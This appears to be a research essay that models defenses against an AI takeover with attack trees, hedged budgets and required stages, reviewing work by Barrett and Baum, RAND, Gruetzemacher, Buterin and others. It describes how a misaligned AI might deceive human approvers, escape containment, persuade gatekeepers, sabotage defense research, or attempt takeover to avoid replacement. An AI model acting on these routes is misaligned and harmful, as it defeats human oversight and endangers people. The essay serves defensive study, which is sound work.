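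Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, raise the problem of shared failures for techniques meant to keep AI systems from wanting to do harm. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, the same as for one technique. The beta-factor formula covers the cases in between. If a tenth of each technique's failures are shared by all ten, they all fail together about 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as in the independent case.

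They then compare seven real techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to give up performance for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure conditions, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't give a value for β. They recommend that researchers often favor a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but under the same conditions as the others.

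Using AI systems as defenders could add a shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one AI writes, another defends and a third tests. If all three come from the same source, they may have the same blind spots, so the first could introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third doesn't test for. The paper cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favors models similar to itself. If a defender used copies of one model to guard b, c1 and c2, a single blind spot could make all three defenses fail together.

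### Adding required stages on purpose

A defender can change the tree as well as defend it, for example by requiring several people to approve an action, so that an AI has to get past each of them. Suppose factories change what they produce only after several people approve, and the AI has a 20% chance of deceiving any one of them.

| Approvers | AI's chance if they are deceived independently | If 10% of deceptions work on everyone | If 50% do |
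|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2% | 10% |

The gain multiplies only in the second column. If the approvers all read the same AI-written summary, one false summary may deceive them all, and if they approve through the same software, one exploit may be enough to forge every signature. Once there are two or three approvers, giving them separate sources of information would help the defender more than adding more people.

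The approvals must also cover every route through the stage. If the AI can change the machines' settings directly, it doesn't need to deceive the approvers. The rule then lengthens one of the two routes without creating a stage that the AI must pass through.

Adding a required stage can protect against errors in the tree. With exponential returns, a second narrow stage adds nothing if the tree is correct, but it helps if each of the two narrow stages has a 5% chance of a missing route. If those chances are independent, spending 3 units on each stage leaves a risk of 0.9%, less than half the 2.2% the defender could reach by hedging with C. The risk rises to 1.4% if the two missing routes have a beta factor of 10%. If the missing routes always occur together, the risk is 5.2%, and the defender needs C as a hedge again.

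### The cost of moving money

All of these budgets are fixed in advance. A defender that could move money freely would have less need to hedge, because it could start by putting everything on b, then switch to C if it learned of another route through B.

Suppose a missing route always comes to light before the AI uses it, and the defender can then recover a share r of what it spent on b and move that money to C. The best initial amount for b, up to the whole budget, is

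x = 2/(2 − r) × ln((1 − ε)/(ε(1 − r))).

| Share recovered | Units on b at first | Units on C at first | AI's chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 3.06 | 2.2% |
| Half | 4.85 | 1.15 | 1.3% |
| All | 6 | 0 | 0.5% |

Once the defender can recover about two-thirds of the money, concentrating everything on b is again the best way to start. Guards and analysts can change jobs fairly easily, but locks built into factory machinery and the political effort behind a law on factory owners have almost no value anywhere else. If the first sign of the missing route is a successful takeover, the defender recovers nothing.

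There is a more optimistic result from computer security. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) study a defender who initially knows none of the attack routes. After each attack, the defender sees the path taken and gradually moves money from steps nobody has attacked to the steps on that path. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit approaches what it would be against the best fixed defense chosen with full knowledge of the system from the start.

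The proof requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move money without penalty. A takeover violates the first condition, and much of the spending on b would violate the second. Under this method, the defender also spends nothing on a route until someone has used it, which is too late for a takeover. The method could still help with smaller incidents, such as an AI opening cloud accounts under false names, if these reveal routes that a takeover would also need.

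In Böhme and Moore's model, moderate uncertainty leads a firm that can add defenses later to buy 9 at the start instead of 12. The return on its security spending rises from 31% to 53%, but successful attacks also become more common, from 2.4% of rounds to 6.1%. That is a good trade for a business, but a terrible one if any of those attacks could be a takeover. Böhme and Moore also find that, at moderate uncertainty, costs the firm can't recover lead it to buy more defenses at the start.

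Attackers can often change course with less effort than defenders. After British banks introduced PINs for card payments, fraud in shops fell, but criminals began using cloned cards at foreign cash machines and stolen card details for remote purchases. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not how fast it happened. In *How Deep Is Your Defense-in-Depth?*, Ling, Černý and colleagues (2025) model attackers who change route in the middle of an attack. In one example, the first attempt on a route has an 80% chance of success, but failure triggers tighter controls that lower the chance to 60% for the next attempt. The attacker therefore switches to a second route, where the chance of success is 70%. They show that a defense that ignores such switching can perform arbitrarily worse than one that allows for it.

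In the arms race that Dewri and colleagues simulated, attack and defense strategies kept changing until about the 500th generation. They settled only because the attack tree never changed, and any change to the network could start them shifting again. Dewri and colleagues therefore suggest judging a new defense plan partly by how little it differs from the old one, so that earlier spending isn't lost. That standard also favors hedging, because if a missing route in B turns up, a defender who split the budget has 2.94 units in the wrong place, compared with 6 for one who put everything on b.

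## Which stages of an AI takeover are required, and whether they can be hardened

In the example tree, stages A, B and C are required by assumption. For a real takeover, someone has to show that no plan can skip a given stage, and then count the routes through it. Published models of AI catastrophe do more to show which stages are required than to count the routes through them. Small differences in how people draw these models also change which defenses look worth buying.

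### A fault tree of superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that seizes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. They considered only AIs that become superintelligent through recursive self-improvement, in which an initial "seed" AI builds better and better successors. Six conditions must all hold:

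1. This kind of takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

Each condition is a required stage, but defenders can't work on all of them. They can't change the first, which is a fact about the world, and the fifth depends mostly on whether very intelligent minds tend to become cooperative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nothing could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage, which would make the sixth impossible to work on. That leaves them the seed AI, containment and goal safety.

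The seed AI stage is wide. The tree has seven routes through it:

- general AI that emerges from a network of AIs
- any other general AI
- an AI that is below human level at most things but very good at AI research
- a design based partly on the human brain
- any other new design
- a complete emulation of a human brain
- any other seed AI

Brain emulation takes three steps (scanning a brain, turning the scan into usable data, and running the simulation), so stopping any one of them blocks that route. Blocking the whole stage means stopping one step in each of its seven routes. By the duality rule, this gives three blocking sets of seven steps each, which differ only in which brain emulation step they include. Three of the seven routes are catch-alls that begin with "any other" and are too vague for a specific defense.

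A review board with authority over all AI research could cover even the catch-alls, and Barrett and Baum connect such boards to every route. They expect the boards to work better against large, dedicated projects than against an AI that emerges from infrastructure like the internet. A national board could miss secret projects and would have no authority over foreign ones.

### How much depends on one gate

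The containment stage has two parts. Takeoff limits keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and superintelligence containment keeps a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if one part "or" the other fails, but in the next sentence they use "and".

Takeoff limits can fail in six ways, because a takeoff can be fast or slow and can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Containment of a superintelligence can fail in two ways, because either the developers don't use any or the AI escapes.

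| Gate | Minimal ways for containment to fail | Blocking sets |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 6 + 2 = 8 | one, with eight steps |
| AND | 6 × 2 = 12 | two, one with six steps and one with two |

With an AND gate, a defender could leave takeoff alone and make sure that every superintelligence is contained and can't escape. That would achieve nothing with an OR gate unless the defender also stopped all six kinds of takeoff, and the tree shows no intervention for the three fast ones.

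An AND gate fits their definition better, because they define containment as anything that keeps an AI from becoming a superintelligence with a decisive advantage, and either part would do that by itself. But a programmer who coded the tree from the first sentence would get the opposite advice.

Barrett and Baum deliberately leave two other gates undecided, labeled "AND/OR?", in one of their two drawings of the goal safety stage. The drawing lists four kinds of measure that developers could build into a seed AI (safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction, and anything else), plus measures taken during takeoff. If the AI accepts correction, its initial goals may not matter, but safe goals may be useless if they change as the AI improves itself. So it's unclear whether one measure is enough or all are necessary.

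The next table shows what this uncertainty could mean. It assumes, for illustration, that each of the five measures has an independent 50% chance of working.

| Built-in measures | Built-in measures and measures during takeoff | Fewest measures that must work | Chance that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one is enough | either is enough | 1 | 3% |
| all four needed | either is enough | 1 | 47% |
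| any one is enough | both needed | 2 | 53% |
| all four needed | both needed | 5 | 97% |

Only the gates differ between rows; the measures are equally reliable in all of them. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability. If the probabilities are equal, the average is 50%, which is little help in planning a defense. Research on which gates are right could be more useful than a better estimate of any one measure's reliability.

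Whether a stage is required also depends on the tree's scope. *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) contains a simpler tree with four required conditions: superintelligence is possible, someone builds it, it gains a decisive advantage, and its actions are unsafe. Creating a seed AI is required in the more complex tree, but it is one of two routes in this one because humans can also build a superintelligence directly.

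Neither tree covers how an escaped superintelligence would dominate the world. In a footnote to the longer paper, Barrett and Baum mention that society could take containment measures outside the AI itself, but they don't model such measures, which would include factory locks, laboratory checks and emergency plans. So their trees can't be used to determine whether something like stage B of the example tree is required.

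### Newer models

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of risk from a hazard to the resulting harm. Its pathway for sudden loss of control includes physical steps. The hazard is a superintelligent AI, which creates bioweapons and builds drones, leading to human extinction. The paper takes these details from a work of fiction.

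Most of the defenses in that model come early, such as halting development when AI nears dangerous levels of automated research. Chin explains that people who worry about this risk usually try to prevent superintelligence or align it, so they have worked less on concrete scenarios. The paper's model of biological misuse has both early and late defenses, from limits on AI design tools to measures that would make a pandemic less severe.

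A diagram of a single path can't show which stages are required. Because it shows no alternatives, blocking any step appears to stop the takeover. Chin doesn't assign probabilities and acknowledges that each pathway is one scenario among many.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from safety engineering that describes a system as a control loop instead of a tree of failures. (This is Steve Barrett, not the Anthony Barrett of the fault tree.) A controller acts on a process, sensors report back, and an accident happens when the loop no longer keeps the process within safe limits. This can happen even if every part works as designed, and a fault tree built from broken parts would miss such an accident.

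The method could reveal routes that belong in a takeover tree, especially where people gradually stop supervising an AI. So far the researchers have applied it to a simple loop, using an intelligence agency's chat-monitoring system as the example. They haven't fully addressed systems with several AI agents or AIs that improve themselves, and they call its use for superintelligence an open question.

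### Four candidates for required stages

Two other lists come closer to the stages of the example tree. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the think tank RAND writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help and hide its actions, and survive without human support. His team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail.

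In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an out-of-control AI would depend on: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. He argues that an advanced AI needs all five to function at global scale, though some of them might be enough for it to survive locally.

These lists and the replies to them suggest four stages that may be required. The table lists only some of the possible routes and defenses.

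| Stage | Known routes | Proposed hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | the developer's data centers; rented servers; hacked computers; consumer devices | limits on an AI's tools and permissions; treaties on advanced chips; plans for shutting down data centers |
| Physical production | robots; existing factories; people the AI hires or coerces | robots that stop without regular human authorization; physical off switches for power plants |
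| Mass-casualty or coercive means | nuclear, biological or chemical weapons; sabotage of food, water or power | fewer warheads; pandemic monitoring; cleaner indoor air; controls on dangerous chemicals and equipment |
| Defeat of organized resistance | persuasion; concealment; threats; hacking the defenders; control of security forces | local control of security; response plans; resilient food supplies; AI tools that detect manipulation |

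### Computing power

An AI has to run on something, so computing power is the easiest of the four to justify as a requirement. But stage A of the example tree requires computing power *outside the developer's control*, and an AI whose developer trusts it can skip that stage. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a misaligned AI gains power while the company that built it and the US government both trust it, so closing a1, a2 and a3 would not have stopped it.

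The other candidates have the same problem. A broadly defined stage is more certain to be required, but there are also more ways to complete it. For example, a takeover needs computing power, but blocking all access to it would mean shutting down machines that billions of people rely on. Defenders could perhaps block access through cloud providers, but a takeover doesn't require that particular source.

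The best time to defend this stage is before an AI spreads. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting where an AI is deployed, what tools it can use and what it has permission to do. In a November 2025 RAND report, Vermeer examined ways to counter a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, and concluded that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet would severely disrupt society and probably wouldn't work completely, because the network has so many redundant paths. Specialized programs that hunt the AI or compete with it for computing resources remain speculative.

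### Physical production

Vermeer argues that an AI trying to cause extinction would need to be self-sufficient. Some people would survive the first attack, so the AI would have to keep operating and attacking after the society that maintained its power plants had collapsed.

An AI that wanted control could keep people alive and have them do the work. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed. Once in control, it could build its own factories. It would not need production capacity before the takeover, so stage B would drop out of the example tree, and a defender who had put the whole budget on b would not have made the takeover any harder.

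Gruetzemacher's proposals for this stage rely on hardware. Robots would need regular cryptographic authorization from equipment that humans control, and no software could override the requirement. Large power plants would keep physical shutdown controls that hacking can't bypass. He presents both as examples that experts would need to work out in much more detail, and warns that many such measures may do little unless countries adopt them widely. A factory that built robots without the authorization chip would give an AI another way through this stage.

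### Mass-casualty or coercive means

Vermeer's team examined three ways an AI might cause extinction. They concluded that even launching all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. They considered engineered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, but large-scale production of much stronger greenhouse gases could.

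In its reply, the Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's population. That figure understates what the conquest took, because German troops had already invaded and could occupy the country. But the objection still holds, and the ability of scattered survivors to rebuild (the resilience layer in the three-layer model of extinction) offers much less protection against a takeover than against extinction.

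The reply also points out that an AI wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND chose. If a takeover requires only a credible threat, there are many more ways to complete the stage. The reply suggests that the AI could instead gain power through persuasion, in which case the stage may not be required at all.

The best experimental evidence concerns one route, biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks, even though leading models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The researchers registered their plan in advance and used independent judges. Most of the few earlier hands-on studies had ten participants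 or fewer.

The trial suggests that practical laboratory skill was still an obstacle for beginners who had good advice. It doesn't rule out this route for an AI attempting a takeover, because the models are now more than a year old and the trial tested AI helping people rather than AI carrying out its own plan. An AI with money could also hire experienced staff instead of teaching novices.

### Defeat of organized resistance

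This stage is required almost by definition, since an AI that humans can still stop hasn't taken over. It is also the stage an AI can complete in the most varied ways. The AI can win a fight, prevent one from starting, or get the people who would resist to change sides.

Chin offers the 1973 coup in Chile as a historical parallel. That March, President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44%. Six months later the military overthrew him, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. Allende's popular support did little to protect his government once the armed forces had turned against it. If an AI ran most of a country's weapons and police systems, elected leaders could be in the same position.

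RAND has also run exercises on how people might respond to a "robot insurgency", in which an AI takes control of robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants emphasized that a successful response would depend on preparations made before the crisis. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. An exercise like this can show where plans are missing, but it can't show whether the plans would work, because the people who write the scenario decide what the AI can do.

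### Can safeguards hold against a superintelligence?

Many people doubt that any of these stages can be closed to a superintelligence. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes what he considers the strongest version of this view, that only another superintelligent agent can keep a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage. If that is true, locks, laws and human guards can't keep any stage closed for long.

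Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), propose the opposite hypothesis, that engineers can build safeguards on the limits of physics, computation and information theory, which even a superintelligence has to obey. In their example, Alice and Bob exchange a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. Each time AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders add a layer. They move the keys offline, shield the equipment from radio signals, switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, which encrypts the message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No amount of computing power can break this encryption.

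The layers of defense are supposed to use up the AI's time and resources and make its actions easier to detect, so that humans can respond. They harden most steps in the tree without making them impossible.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* replies that ordinary humans have already defeated several of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm reached equipment that was disconnected from the internet, and people can be manipulated into opening a shielded room or handing over a key. The safeguards would also need repeated, thorough evaluation. This could take years, and a fast takeoff wouldn't leave that much time.

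The two sides agree most about people, because an AI that can persuade someone can get around any mathematical guarantee. In an informal experiment over a decade ago, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. The AI side often won, but not always. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's defense relies partly on that uncertainty, since if several people must act together to bypass a control, the AI has to persuade all of them.

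The reply calls this the stronger part of the RAND paper, but expresses doubt that the AI's chance would become as small as RAND suggests. It also raises the problem of putting enough people in front of every weapon, power plant, water supply and connected car. Some invented numbers illustrate how the AI's chance depends on both the length of the human chain and the number of systems. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading each person, independently of the others, and that any one of 1,000 systems would be enough for its plan.

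| People who must agree | AI's chance at one system | Chance of getting into at least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Longer chains can make up for a large number of systems, because each additional person divides the AI's chance of success by ten. As with approvals in a factory, this fails if one lie works on everybody. If each failed attempt also has a 10% chance of exposing the AI and ending its campaign, its chance of success against three-person chains drops from 63% to about 1%. A safeguard that three people can report on may therefore be worth much more than its chance of stopping a single attempt suggests.

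Two objections remain. An AI that invents a new kind of weapon wouldn't have to go through any of the guarded systems. And governments may never pay for the guards, since few leaders think the threat is real. There is still a case for hardening, because it would protect against any dangerous AI, including one built by criminals or a hostile state, which aligning one company's models can't do.

### Buterin's case for late defenses

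The ending of *AI 2027* in which humanity loses describes a specific plan to defend against. An AI called Consensus-1 secretly releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030. They spread quietly until the AI triggers them. Most people then die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario lets the AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. He describes several defenses already under development. Better indoor air might cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 18, so each case of a disease as contagious as measles would infect about one other person instead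 of up to 18.

Testing is the weak point because the weapons in the scenario are meant to go unnoticed. If the tests miss the disease, transmission falls only sixfold and each case still infects three people. Buterin expects continuous genetic monitoring of the environment to detect unfamiliar viruses, which would make undetected worldwide spread much less likely.

He gives three preconditions for these defenses to work:

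- Consensus-1 doesn't control all the local authorities in charge of physical security.
- It can't disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking them.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defenses.

The defender needs all three, so the AI has at least three ways around the biological defenses. Buterin thinks the first depends on choices that governments have yet to make, and argues that the other two are winnable. He expects software to eventually favor defenders against hacking, because developers with AI bug-finders can remove flaws before release. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have AI assistants that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. If time is short, it might be enough to give these assistants to politicians, officials and other important decision-makers.

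Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if a friendly AI of similar ability helped. He also thinks a real conflict would be messier than the one in *AI 2027*. But he objects that no such friendly AI exists in that scenario. The company never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and by the time somebody else might, the misaligned AIs could sabotage the work.

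Abram Demski, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, adds that the best AIs would design all the advanced defenses, and in this scenario those AIs are allied against humans. They could fail to produce the defenses that mattered, or produce poor versions. Defenses at every stage would then share a cause of failure. Demski also expects a superintelligence to find a better method than any that humans can anticipate, which implies that the tree is missing routes.

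Tom Davidson replies that the sabotage might be visible. A company could ask human experts for the 50 most promising defenses and compare their list with the AI's. If a great idea were missing from the AI's list, that would be some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo doubts that people would agree on what an omission meant. He accepts that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried employees.

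The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who will build the filters and sensors, and when, and less about whether they work. The sabotage objection is weakest for simple defenses that people install before any AI is superintelligent. For example, an air filter already in a school doesn't need an AI's cooperation to work in 2030. The objection is much stronger for the most advanced devices Buterin imagines, such as wearables that manufacture medicines on demand, which humans couldn't design or check without AI.

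In another comment, Yudkowsky doubts that people will build defenses early. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared, and notes that even the Covid-19 pandemic didn't lead to large investments in preventing the next one.

### Resilience as a deterrent

Hardening might also discourage an AI from attempting a takeover. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. Gruetzemacher makes a similar claim about resilience in general, which he divides into two kinds. One keeps it physically possible for humans to regain control, turning "impossible" recoveries into "extremely costly" ones. The other prepares society to survive emergency measures it might have to take, such as shutting down networks or power plants.

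The second kind matters because a threat deters only if it is credible. Cutting off power could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so an AI might reasonably expect leaders to back down. More resilient supplies of food and medicine would make it easier for leaders to carry out a shutdown.

Hardening could deter an AI that has enough to lose from a failed takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and leaving things as they are is worth s. An AI that maximizes its expected payoff attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is higher than s. If s is 0.5, hardening that lowers the chance from 60% to 40% prevents the attempt, even though it doesn't make any step impossible. But if the AI expects its developer to replace it next month, s may be 0.01, and the same hardening doesn't deter it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges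 this problem.

Deterrence therefore suits the AI Buterin describes, which already has power and something to lose. Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence can't be deterred concerns an AI that already has a decisive advantage, so it isn't a direct objection. Hardening is supposed to make an AI doubt that it can get one. But an AI that sees new defenses coming may act before they are finished, so announcing a long construction program could increase the danger in the meantime.

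Gruetzemacher presents resilience as politically easier than pausing AI development and technically more certain than alignment. That is plausible for food supplies and backup power, which would also help in other disasters. It is less plausible for the strongest measures, since he also writes that preparing for large-scale shutdowns would be politically difficult and that no country could contain a widely distributed AI alone. His framework also leaves out detection, which matters because a shutdown plan does not deter an AI that expects to stay hidden until it has won.
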